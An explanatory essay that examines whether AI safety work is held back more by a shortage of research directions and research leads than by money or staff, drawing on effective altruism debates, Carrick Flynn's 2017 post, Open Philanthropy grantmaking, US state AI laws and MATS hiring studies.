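# Is AI safety short of research directions rather than people or money?

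## What it means to say that AI safety is short of ideas

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not. Governance researchers study the laws, institutions and company practices that could reduce the danger. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. People in and around that movement have argued for more than a decade about what the field most lacks.

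The ideas-constrained view holds that AI safety lacks promising research directions and people to set them, so extra money or staff adds little. A research direction, or agenda, is a line of questions defined well enough for several researchers to work on it. Carrick Flynn made a version of this argument about AI policy in 2017, and others have made it about technical research. If the view is right, a donor who pays for fifty more junior researchers gets little for the money, and would do better to look for one person who can set a worthwhile agenda for fifty researchers.

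### Bottlenecks

A field's bottleneck, or constraint, is the input that would currently increase its useful output most if the field had a little more of it. An input can be indispensable without being the bottleneck. For example, no research institute could run without money, but one that already has a year's spare budget may gain almost nothing from another grant.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours proposed a way to compare the value of people and funding in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A cause is short of a type of talent if adding a paid worker of that type would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. In economic terms, output has a higher elasticity with respect to the talent, meaning that a one per cent increase in the talent raises output by more than a one per cent increase in the money needed to hire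 it. 80,000 Hours argued that raising salaries may not end such a shortage. It accepted that money always converts into talent at some rate, but said the rate can be very poor when training takes years or when higher pay attracts few suitable people.

The reference entry *Constraints on effective altruism* describes two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anybody suitable. The other has under $1 million, has heard from several good candidates and cannot pay them. If both belonged to the same field, a statement about what the field lacks would be wrong about one of them. AI safety has this problem on a larger scale. A team that tests language models may have a queue of experiments and too few engineers, while a governance institute may have staff and money but no settled view on which policies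 would help.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Saying that AI safety is short of ideas can mean two things. The strong claim is that more money and people add nothing until there are new research directions. The weak claim is that directions and research leads (senior researchers who choose what a team works on and supervise it) are the scarcest input, but that other inputs still add something. A donor who believes the strong claim should hold on to the money, while one who believes the weak claim should keep funding junior researchers but pay much more for leads.

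Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the starkest version of the strong claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that a billion dollars put into the field "would produce mostly noise", arguing that researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and that the field cannot recognise real progress. He also did not expect much from paying proven geniuses from other disciplines $5 million each, because they made their names in fields where good results can quickly be told from bad ones. He had slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who produced good work, and he granted that gifted people in their twenties who had done the reading stood a better chance than a random person. His case rests on his own judgement of other people's research, which many of those people would dispute.

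A more moderate version came from an exchange on the forum LessWrong. Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) argued that the field could absorb more money if it built more training places, research groups and capacity to assess applicants. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that nobody yet knew how to frame the problem, so the usual ways of scaling up would fail. When Steiner pressed him, Wentworth agreed that paying small teams to try different approaches made sense at small scale and probably at the current margin. He worried that very large sums would reward people for looking good to funders. Since a bottleneck depends on what the next unit of funding would achieve, his position amounts to the weak claim with steeply falling returns.

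### Shortages that look alike

Several different shortages would look the same to an outsider, who would see unspent money, rejected applicants and few new organisations. If the field lacks paid posts, capable people have questions to work on and someone to guide them, and need only a salary. If it lacks grant reviewers, good proposals wait unread or lose out to established organisations that need less checking. If it lacks supervisors, research leads have more questions than they have time to pursue. Steiner described being in this position, with enough experiments in mind on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to occupy about one other person, but no time to run them himself. If the field lacks managers, it has the questions and the expertise but nobody to run the team. A field is short of ideas only if filling all these gaps would still leave its researchers with too little worth doing.

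The number of vacancies for senior researchers cannot show whether AI safety lacks research directions or supervision, because the same person often supplies both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published material on the subject, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while organisations struggle to find senior researchers to mentor them. Hiring managers described the same difficulty to the training programme MATS. The review lists grantmakers and experienced operations staff as separate shortages, and adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Scarce directions would produce a surplus of juniors, but so would scarce supervision, even if directions were plentiful.

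### The argument in four premises

Stated as an argument, the ideas-constrained view needs four premises:

1. The important questions in AI safety are too ill-defined for most researchers to work on.
2. Few people can define them, and those people are hard to spot in advance.
3. Money and junior staff do not produce such people quickly.
4. The directions already available are too few or too weak to absorb more effort.

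In his reply to Steiner, Wentworth gives a mechanism for the claim about ill-defined questions. An organisation grows by splitting a problem into parts that people can work on at the same time. If nobody understands the problem well enough to split it, new staff have no part to work on. Without that understanding, nobody knows what to put in a textbook or training course either.

Buyers have trouble spotting the right people. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who could probably cure cancer within five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way. But Bezos does not know what that way is, and cannot tell a person who does know from the thousands who wrongly believe they do. A rich donor to AI safety would be in the same position without advisers who could judge the work. The premise is therefore partly a claim about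 grant review, and better reviewers would weaken it.

Yudkowsky and Steiner differed on whether money can produce research leads. Yudkowsky said that he had tried hard to replace himself and did not know how to train the ability he was looking for. Steiner expected researchers to join an organisation, earn a reputation through good work there, and leave to found another. If Steiner is right, the number of future leads depends on how many people the field trains now, so the field should not wait for leads before hiring.

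The claim that AI safety is short of ideas depends on the premise about existing directions, and the other premises cannot replace it. Even if the deepest questions are confused and very few people can clarify them, money will still buy useful work if there are enough shallower questions. Steiner thought there were, and that a research group needs spare ideas and useful conversation more than a single vision. Another participant argued that the confusion is itself a reason to hire, because if nobody knows which framing is right, many people should try many framings, and they can do so without waiting for a supervisor or a standard curriculum. The disagreement is about how much a researcher achieves without a lead.

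### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten leads each supervise four junior researchers, and each supervised junior produces one unit of useful research a year, for a total of 40. Donors have funded all 100 available juniors, so the other 60 work without a lead.

If unsupervised juniors produce nothing, neither the other 60 nor an extra junior would add anything, while another lead would add four units by supervising four of the 60. In that case the strong claim is true, at least for that year.

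If an unsupervised junior instead produces a fifth as much as a supervised one, the 60 add 12 units, for a total of 52. One more lead raises the output of four juniors from 0.2 to 1 each, so supervision alone adds 3.2 units, as much as 16 extra unsupervised juniors. Leads are still by far the scarcest input, but another junior now adds some output. In general, if an unsupervised junior produces *u* units, one more lead adds 4(1 − *u*), which equals the output of 4(1 − *u*)/*u* unsupervised juniors. At *u* = 0.5, a lead adds as much as four of them. The ratio grows without limit as *u* approaches zero, and the weak claim becomes the strong one only at zero. Yudkowsky's remark about noise suggests that *u* might even be negative, because poor work makes good work harder to find. At *u* = −0.1, the 60 would reduce the field's output by six units a year.

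The result changes again if supervised juniors can become leads. If one in 20 does so after three years, the 40 supervised juniors yield two new leads. If recruits keep the number of juniors at 100, output then rises from 52 units to 58.4, or from 40 to 48 if unsupervised work is worthless. Funding those 40 juniors therefore produces future leads as well as research. The 60 unsupervised juniors add no leads, unless some learn to lead on their own or the larger pool allows leads to choose better trainees. The number of leads grows by a fifth every three years, so it takes about eleven years to double even if none leave. A donor who expects the decisive period of AI development within three years would place no value on these future leads.

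The strong claim therefore assumes that extra juniors produce nothing now and will not become leads later. The weak claim needs only a large gap between supervised and unsupervised work.

The example needs small changes to show whether a lead is valuable for ideas or for supervision. Suppose somebody publishes a list of well-defined questions, and unsupervised juniors who work from it produce 0.5 units instead of 0.2. The field gains 18 units, which is more than it would gain from five new leads. If the list makes no difference, the juniors lacked guidance rather than questions. Hiring research managers so that each lead can supervise five juniors would add eight units without any new ideas.

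### Talent gaps and funding gaps

The debate in effective altruism began with money, because the movement's best-known early organisation, the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised people on where to donate. Many members chose "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. By 2013 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was describing the organisation as somewhat "money heavy and knowledge poor". 80,000 Hours quoted that passage two years later when it urged members to fill talent gaps instead.

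AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for safety research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. According to 80,000 Hours, some funders wanted to support more researchers but could not find them, while others doubted that the research could make progress and were waiting for a demonstration that it could. The label "talent gap" covered both problems, although the second sounds much more like a shortage of convincing research directions.

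The label also misled people. Richard Ngo, in *The career and the community* (2019), recalled that talented recent graduates took it as an invitation, failed to find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours had already issued a correction in 2018. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* said that fields lack specific skills, and that the more specific the skill, the less likely it is that a generally able person can supply it. It listed "insights", meaning new ideas about how to solve a problem, as a bottleneck separate from funding and from leadership and management. Several organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey had reported that neither money nor hiring was holding them back. The article said that the people AI lacked included machine-learning researchers capable of field-defining work, and policy researchers able to do "disentanglement research", Flynn's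 term for turning confused questions into ones that others can study. It also warned that bottlenecks shift quickly. Some posts that had been hard to fill two years earlier were now attracting more strong applicants than employers could rank.

One such applicant described the experience in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in early 2019. The author had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students, applied for 20 positions, spent seven to eight weeks of full-time work on the applications and received no offer. Jan Kulveit responded in *What to do with people?* (2019) that the movement did not know how to use even thousands of people, apart from having them earn to give. He thought it lacked structure, and wanted its leaders to break large problems into sub-problems and delegate them. His proposal depends on somebody being able to break the problems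 down, and people who hold the ideas-constrained view deny that anyone can do this for the hardest questions.

Days later, Toon Alfrink gave a different explanation in *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019). The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, and Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organisations could use the money to put those people to work. He suspected that grantmakers had too few staff to vet these organisations. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision.

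These were anecdotes, and the grantmakers who replied to Alfrink only partly agreed. A manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected and had spare time to vet them. About half were clearly not good enough. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said that the easy grants had already been made, and that the remaining cases typically involved a person with a vague idea who needed help to sharpen it, find a team and plan the project. Another commenter said the tightest limit was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers had to consult about ambitious proposals in areas such as AI alignment. Extra reviewers would help less than expected if they all had to consult the same few people.

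By 2020, people had proposed so many constraints on effective altruism that Agarwalla (2020) listed them in *Collection of constraints in EA*, including weak networks, aversion to risk and poor coordination. Funding then rose sharply, and 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that about $46 billion was committed to the movement, a figure that could easily be off by $10 billion. About $16.5 billion of the total belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The article judged that funds had grown faster than the number of people. It treated the quality of ideas as a third input, comparable to productivity in models of economic growth, but estimated only the other two. It suggested tracking ideas by whether the expected return on the best available use of resources was rising or falling.

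## Carrick Flynn's 2017 argument about undefined questions in AI policy

The claim that ideas are the missing input in AI governance goes back at least to September 2017, when Carrick Flynn published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn had met many talented people who wanted to work on AI policy, and the post explained why he thought the field could not yet use most of them. He had been the main recruiter for over a year at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he also managed its AI strategy programme. He wrote the post in a private capacity, and it now carries the label "No longer endorsed" without an explanation, so it is evidence only of what he thought at the time.

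### Why policy had to wait for research

Flynn separated AI strategy research from AI policy implementation. Strategy research asks how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Implementation is the work of getting policies adopted and carried out, for example by lobbying or working in government. He thought strategy research was stuck because its central questions were huge, vague and tangled together. They included whether one group or several would control advanced AI, how to dampen an arms race, and how openly researchers should publish. For example, open publication might look harmless if many groups will build advanced AI anyway, but dangerous if it speeds up a race between two of them.

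Flynn made up the term "disentanglement research" for work in areas where the "core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined". It is a type of research, like quantitative research, that people can do in any field. His main example of somebody good at it was Bostrom. When a commenter asked which existing disciplines came closest, Flynn suggested very good analytic philosophy, and added the economists Thomas Schelling and Ronald Coase and, less confidently, the physicist Richard Feynman. Coase, for example, asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient, and answered that using a market has costs of its own, which later economists could then study.

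Flynn expected the same sequence in AI policy. Disentanglement would produce narrower questions that ordinary specialists could study. Their answers would show which direction policy should take, and many people could then push for specific measures. One good piece of disentanglement might create work for dozens or hundreds of people.

Until then, he thought, people should mostly refrain from proposing policies. He could not tell, for example, whether to recommend loosening intellectual property law for machine learning, founding a national AI laboratory, or making developers strictly liable for accidents. Ordinary political instincts were little help, since he had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively but plausibly, that government regulation of AI might be bad and that weaker cyber security might be good. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because a movement that has just lobbied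 for a law cannot easily get the opposite law passed. Flynn made an exception for three recommendations he thought sound in almost any case: governments should fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, for joint research projects between governments.

Flynn thought few people could do the research all this depended on. He had tried it and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He compared the aptitude to a gift for mathematics or languages, and thought it was only loosely related to other talents. Good work was easy to recognise once finished, but the only way to predict who would do it was a record of earlier success. His evidence does not show that the aptitude is rare, because very few people worked on AI strategy full time in 2017, so few had any chance to build such a record. In technical AI safety, it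 is similarly hard to identify the people who originate research agendas, whom MATS calls Connectors.

Flynn asked anyone with such a record to get in touch. He also wanted specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting and law. Managers and administrators were needed too, as FHI alone had four operations posts to fill within months. He told everyone else, including "extremely talented people", that they would find it hard to contribute directly for now. He advised them to build up their skills and seek influential positions, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once the direction became clear. He still needed several kinds of staff immediately, so his argument supports only the weak claim, that ideas are the scarcest input.

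### The taxonomy that Garfinkel wanted

Flynn admitted that his best advice for doing disentanglement research was to read around, choose a topic and "do magic". Two people who had commented on his draft gave more concrete advice. One of them, Jade Leung, suggested modeling the variables in one part of the field and how they are linked, or breaking a future scenario down into hypotheses that do not overlap and together leave nothing out.

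Ben Garfinkel proposed the question of how AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or leap from roughly its 2017 level to beyond human ability at nearly everything, or follow some path in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler each pictured this differently and struggled to explain their views to one another, partly because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) were so vague. Garfinkel wanted a taxonomy of scenarios so that people could say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. An economist could then study one policy in one scenario without first predicting the future of AI.

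### Objections from reviewers and commenters

Some reviewers of the draft doubted that disentanglement was so central. According to an endnote, they seemed to accept that such research existed. Flynn thought they disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were still unanswered, how much the answers would clarify policy, and whether the next researcher should take up one of those questions or produce new ones. If plenty of useful questions were already available, most of the people he was turning away could have started work. A list of the open questions would have helped settle the disagreement, but he did not give one.

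One commenter, who claimed inside knowledge of policymaking, objected to waiting. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programmes. The commenter argued that if people worried about catastrophic risk held back, governments would still make policy, but with less careful advice. Those who spoke up early would gain influence and could introduce officials to AI as a safety problem before others presented it as a military advantage. This argument assumes only that governments will act whether or not anyone has answered the strategic questions.

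Others thought people would learn more by trying policies than by planning them. One doubted that disentanglement would ever make policy goals clear enough and preferred to "start iterating and create feedback loops". The commenter who objected to waiting added that early, reversible mistakes do less harm than late ones, but conceded that people may not know in advance which mistakes are reversible. Flynn's worry about lock-in therefore applies more to some policies than to others, since a legislature can repeal a reporting rule more easily than two countries can call off an arms race.

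A commenter with experience of the medical establishment questioned the method. If ten clever effective altruists drew up hypotheses about how medicine works as an institution, someone with years in the field could refute them within minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so the field might need people with high-level experience inside them more than it needs theorists. This would still support Flynn's advice to seek government jobs, but for a different reason, since people in those jobs would be doing the research as well as waiting for its results.

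Several readers could not tell what skill Flynn meant by "disentanglement". One searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the word, found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another suggested that someone like Bostrom set a short essay on an ill-defined problem, since Flynn had said that good work was easy to recognise afterwards. Flynn's examples of Schelling and Coase partly describe the skill, but they do not help a recruiter choose between applicants who have not yet produced anything.

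### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

Four years later a funder described much the same problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who had commented on a draft of Flynn's post, led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that since about 2015 the foundation had struggled to find enough grants that met its standard. He named three bottlenecks:

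- **People:** Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He put the number of longtermists at a few thousand.
- **Goals:** The field lacked strategic clarity, meaning knowledge of which intermediate goals would make good outcomes more likely. Without it he could not tell whether some projects would help or do harm.
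- **Projects:** It was hard to define research that would clarify those goals and that people without a longtermist outlook could carry out.

The problems with goals and projects are close to those Flynn described, and Muehlhauser linked to Flynn's 2017 post in a footnote. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought agreement might have declined over the previous few years, though the arrival of more experienced people with more views could partly explain that.

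This is better evidence for the ideas-constrained view than a recruiter's impressions, because Muehlhauser had money to give and could not find enough good uses for it. But it also reflects the standard he applied, since a funder that requires confidence in a project's long-term effects will reject work that a less demanding funder would support.

His account is less encouraging about the remedy. Several people, himself included, had tried to produce strategic clarity, and he was not sure that the field had much more of it than a few years before. The research he had found most informative was mostly forecasts of AI progress and studies of the semiconductor supply chain, which differ from the philosophical work that Flynn took as his model. He advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to work in a government or a leading AI company first, which is similar to what the commenter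 with medical experience had suggested. For others he repeated Flynn's advice to build credibility now and use it when the direction became clearer.

### The survey of 53 goals

Open Philanthropy then funded a survey of specialists. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent a questionnaire to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, meaning goals narrower than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a particular project. An equivalent goal in global health would be to make malaria vaccines cheaper.

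The public announcement has no figures on how far the respondents agreed. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, which was at first open only on request, and set rules on sharing them. The announcement alone therefore doesn't prove either agreement or confusion. By 2022, as the questionnaire shows, people in the field could name dozens of goals, but they lacked a trusted way to choose between them.

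The survey's results also became outdated quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a member of the survey team later commented that this and other events had greatly changed the work to be done and created opportunities to influence policy.

A survey on a narrower subject found much more agreement. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported responses from 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 approached. A majority supported 49 of the 50 safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. These questions were easier, because an expert can favour audits without knowing whether AI progress should speed up or slow down, but legislators could still act on the answers.

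### Laws without strategic clarity

By April 2023, Muehlhauser was willing to recommend policies. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* included licences for developing the most advanced models, independent safety testing, incident reporting and clearer liability for harm. He wrote that much had changed in two years, and that many people were asking him for ideas after recent advances in AI. He did not say that anyone had settled the strategic questions. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good.

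American states have since passed laws that resemble parts of the list. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

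If Flynn's statement that implementation was "mostly stalled" until strategy advanced was a forecast about legislation, these laws count against it. The commenter who expected governments to act anyway was right. The laws don't refute the statement as a claim about which laws would be good, because a law can pass while its effects remain unknown. It is too early to say what these three will achieve, since two are not yet in force and the audits are more than a year away.

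The laws do show a gap in Flynn's short list of safe recommendations, which had no measures like publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. These measures give the public and regulators information at any pace of AI progress, so legislators did not have to decide whether to expect slow or sudden advances. Miles Brundage, another reviewer, came close to proposing such measures when he suggested subsidies for developers who opened themselves to inspection. The laws also create well-defined work, such as deciding what an auditor should examine. Researchers can do this work now, even if the large questions are as confused as Flynn said.

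A government can adopt a policy without knowing that it is right, as US export controls show. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Three years later, people who study AI strategy full time still disagreed about whether restricting chip sales made catastrophe less likely.

### Answers by 2026

That disagreement appears in Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Marsh called near-term AI policy "confusing" and wrote that strategists lacked a shared vocabulary. He was fully comfortable with only a few specific policies, including a congressional committee to investigate AGI and a registry of the location and ownership of AI chips.

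The post also sets out a scheme much like the one Garfinkel had wanted eight years earlier. It sorts the future into four plans:

| Plan | Who directs AI development | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under an international agreement | The US and China slow AI development and check each other's compliance |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | The US builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment research |
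| C | Companies, with the leader somewhat concerned about safety | The leader gathers computing power to buy time for alignment research |
| D | Companies, with the leader unconcerned | The companies race, and a handful of employees work on the risks |

These categories allowed Marsh to make the kind of statement Garfinkel had hoped for. Chip export controls probably help under Plan B if AGI arrives soon, because they deny China computing power. They make Plan A harder, because they encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are difficult to count. This clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, since someone who wants to reach Plan A but expects to end up in another plan still has to weigh the two effects. Flynn had expected clearer questions to lead to policy recommendations, but here they did so only in part.

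The other policies Flynn was undecided about in 2017 have had similar histories. Muehlhauser came to favour clearer liability, but wrote that experts disagreed about every item on his list. In 2022 he weakly supported more government funding for AI research, but a year later he weakly opposed it because it might bring dangerous systems sooner. Marsh was unsure about a government-led "Manhattan Project for AI", which could ease competition between American companies but might also concentrate power.

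Some of the remaining obstacles are political. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, points out that the whole plan depends on an agreement between the US and China by 2029. Better research might improve the terms of that agreement, but governments would still have to want it.

Funders still want research that improves the field's strategic clarity. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked for such research in a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance with a January 2026 deadline, along with work on the details of particular policies. But later that year, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said that staff time was holding back its own growth, and that it especially wanted experienced people who could set strategy and build new programmes.

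## Why people who can set research agendas are scarce

Flynn believed that very few people could turn confused questions into clear ones, and he knew of no way to identify them except by their past work. For technical AI safety, most of the evidence on this comes from MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and has twice interviewed employers and funders about whom they need. MATS has a stake in the answers because it trains the people those employers might hire.

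### The 2024 interviews

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum username) interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts for MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They wanted to test the claim, which they often heard, that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck. They promised the interviewees anonymity and published what they took to be the consensus, without counting how many people held each view. They excluded governance organisations because they had too little data on them.

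The study sorts researchers into three types. A Connector creates new research agendas by linking theory to experiments. The study's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An Iterator, such as Ethan Perez, runs many experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next. An Amplifier understands the research well enough to contribute but is most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Few people fit one type exactly, and the differences fade with experience.

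Most organisations wanted Iterators, and few wanted Connectors:

| Where | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

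The company teams expected experienced Iterators to help with their backlog of experiments and with questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations had mostly grown up around one Connector's idea and needed people to pursue it. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Many MATS applicants, however, hoped to be Connectors. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" hire would help, said that many such people did not have very good ideas.

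Employers' weak demand for people with ideas seems to count against the ideas-constrained view, but an organisation founded on one person's agenda has little reason to hire somebody with a rival agenda, even if the field badly needs that agenda. A commenter compared asking employers about this to "asking a company how many CEOs they want". One of the authors replied that they had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations, and recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. An employer can ask for very few Connectors and still value each one highly, since on those figures each would keep 25 to 50 Iterators busy.

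The funders' answers are harder to dismiss, because funders don't have a founder's agenda to protect. Perhaps the new proposals were weak, so good ideas were scarce even though ideas were plentiful. Or perhaps the funders could not tell a strong new agenda from a weak one, and preferred directions that people they trusted had already approved. Either way, the company teams with long queues of experiments could have used more people, so the strong claim was false for them in 2024.

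The authors judged the claim about research leadership "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders were short of time, and even those organisations often cared more about interpersonal skills than about new insights. Several employers had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. These employers chose candidates who could compromise, because their existing leaders could supply the vision.

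Governance employers may have had different needs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Sam Clarke reported in 2023 that think tanks, non-profits and AI companies wanted governance researchers who could develop a valuable agenda. That fits Muehlhauser's complaint about a lack of strategic clarity. However, the information is three years old, and the review found nothing more comprehensive.

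### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a second MATS study. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. Teichman synthesized impressions and gave no counts, so nobody can measure how far opinion had moved since 2024.

Talented junior researchers were plentiful, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, so the shortage held organisations back even when they had money to hire. They responded by choosing recruits who needed very little supervision. To identify such people, they relied mostly on having worked with them or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had reached internal headcount limits.

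These interviews are direct evidence of a shortage of supervision, but not of a shortage of questions. Employers wanted recruits who could set research agendas because, they said, nobody had time to guide new hires. A researcher who can work alone saves a supervisor's time even in a team with more questions than it can handle. Demand for Iterators to work on established agendas also remained strong, which would be odd if those agendas had run out of useful questions.

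Some of the supervision does not require a Connector. A commenter on the 2024 study pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, considered managers its most important hires and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It wanted managers who had worked in research or engineering and were enthusiastic about its existing agenda. One of the study's authors estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

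### How researchers learn to lead

A manager can run meetings and remove obstacles, but somebody on the team still has to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Researchers call this ability research taste. In 2025, MATS described it as perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to develop.

Interviewees told yams and colleagues about two ways of acquiring the ability to set research agendas. Iterators run many experiments while following the field's debates, and gradually get better at predicting results and designing follow-ups. They do useful work from early on, though some never lead a team. Connectors read widely and argue regularly with experienced researchers. This takes longer and produces little along the way, and the people they most need to argue with are busy and hard to meet. MATS decided to favour Iterators when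 selecting participants, partly because it expected experienced Iterators to often do well in roles meant for Connectors.

If MATS is right about that, the supply of leads depends partly on how many junior researchers the field employs, as Charlie Steiner argued in 2021. Funding may still take a long time to produce leads, but a donor who pays for Iterators gets research in the meantime.

Future leads are also hard to spot. A few interviewees in 2024 trusted intelligence or programming tests, but most agreed that several experts had to talk with a candidate, usually over some weeks. By 2025, employers were complaining that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision. This supports Flynn's claim that the aptitude is hard to predict. The difficulty also makes the shortage worse, because finding new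 leads takes up existing leads' time.

The best-known figures on what happens to trainees come from MATS itself. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80 per cent of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10 per cent founded AI safety organisations. Neither figure shows how many alumni lead teams inside existing organisations, and a founder may run a training programme rather than a research group. MATS is also more prestigious than most fellowships, and some of its participants might have founded organisations anyway. Still, if the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 founded organisations at only a fifth of the MATS rate, there would be 40 to 50 new founders. Even if half of them did not set research agendas, that would be a noticeable addition to a field with few senior researchers.

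### Hiring leads from other fields

Yudkowsky argued against paying eminent outsiders $5 million each because of what he thought alignment research requires. In the list of arguments that MIRI published in 2022, he wrote that a serious contributor must be able to notice fatal difficulties before anybody points them out. His test was whether a person could have written the list unprompted, not just agreed with it. He thought famous scientists would probably fail simply because the ability is rare, and that they might also do worse without the quick feedback of their own fields.

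Yudkowsky thought talent from other fields could be useful. He imagined a world that survives advanced AI, in which half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. His objection therefore applies more to hiring people for their established reputations than to recruiting gifted people early.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Most did not think a researcher had to come up with all the arguments alone to make progress. People do useful work on climate change without having discovered for themselves that the planet is warming. The eight disagreed with one another about his charge that the field avoids its hardest problems, and about whether a core researcher must be able to write a list of arguments like his. Eight people at one company cannot represent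 the whole field, but they were doing the kind of research he was criticising.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepted part of Yudkowsky's criticism. He thought relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems most relevant to existential risk, partly because people tend to choose whatever is easiest to study. But he thought society had put very little effort into alignment, so MIRI's failures were weak evidence about how hard it is. He also expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments, even though companies would be able to sell AI products without solving alignment. If he is right about experiments, outsiders who do best with quick feedback could get it in alignment research, which would greatly weaken Yudkowsky's case against hiring them. Christiano mostly stated these disagreements without arguing for them.

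The MATS interviews suggest that how easily AI safety organisations can hire from outside the field depends on the type of person. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors this way, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a long time on it. Iterators could move across, although they might need six months or more of extra training. Organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who knew little about the field. Money can therefore buy management fairly quickly, but it is much less able to buy the judgement needed to choose research questions or to mentor somebody learning to choose them.

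### AI as a source of research ideas

Leads would matter less if AI systems could choose good questions themselves, but most of the technical organisations in the 2025 MATS study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. The AI researchers Owen interviewed for the research group Epoch AI (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024) also considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2022 he predicted that AI would help to generate ideas and find their flaws, at least in a small way, well before it could double the pace of AI research.

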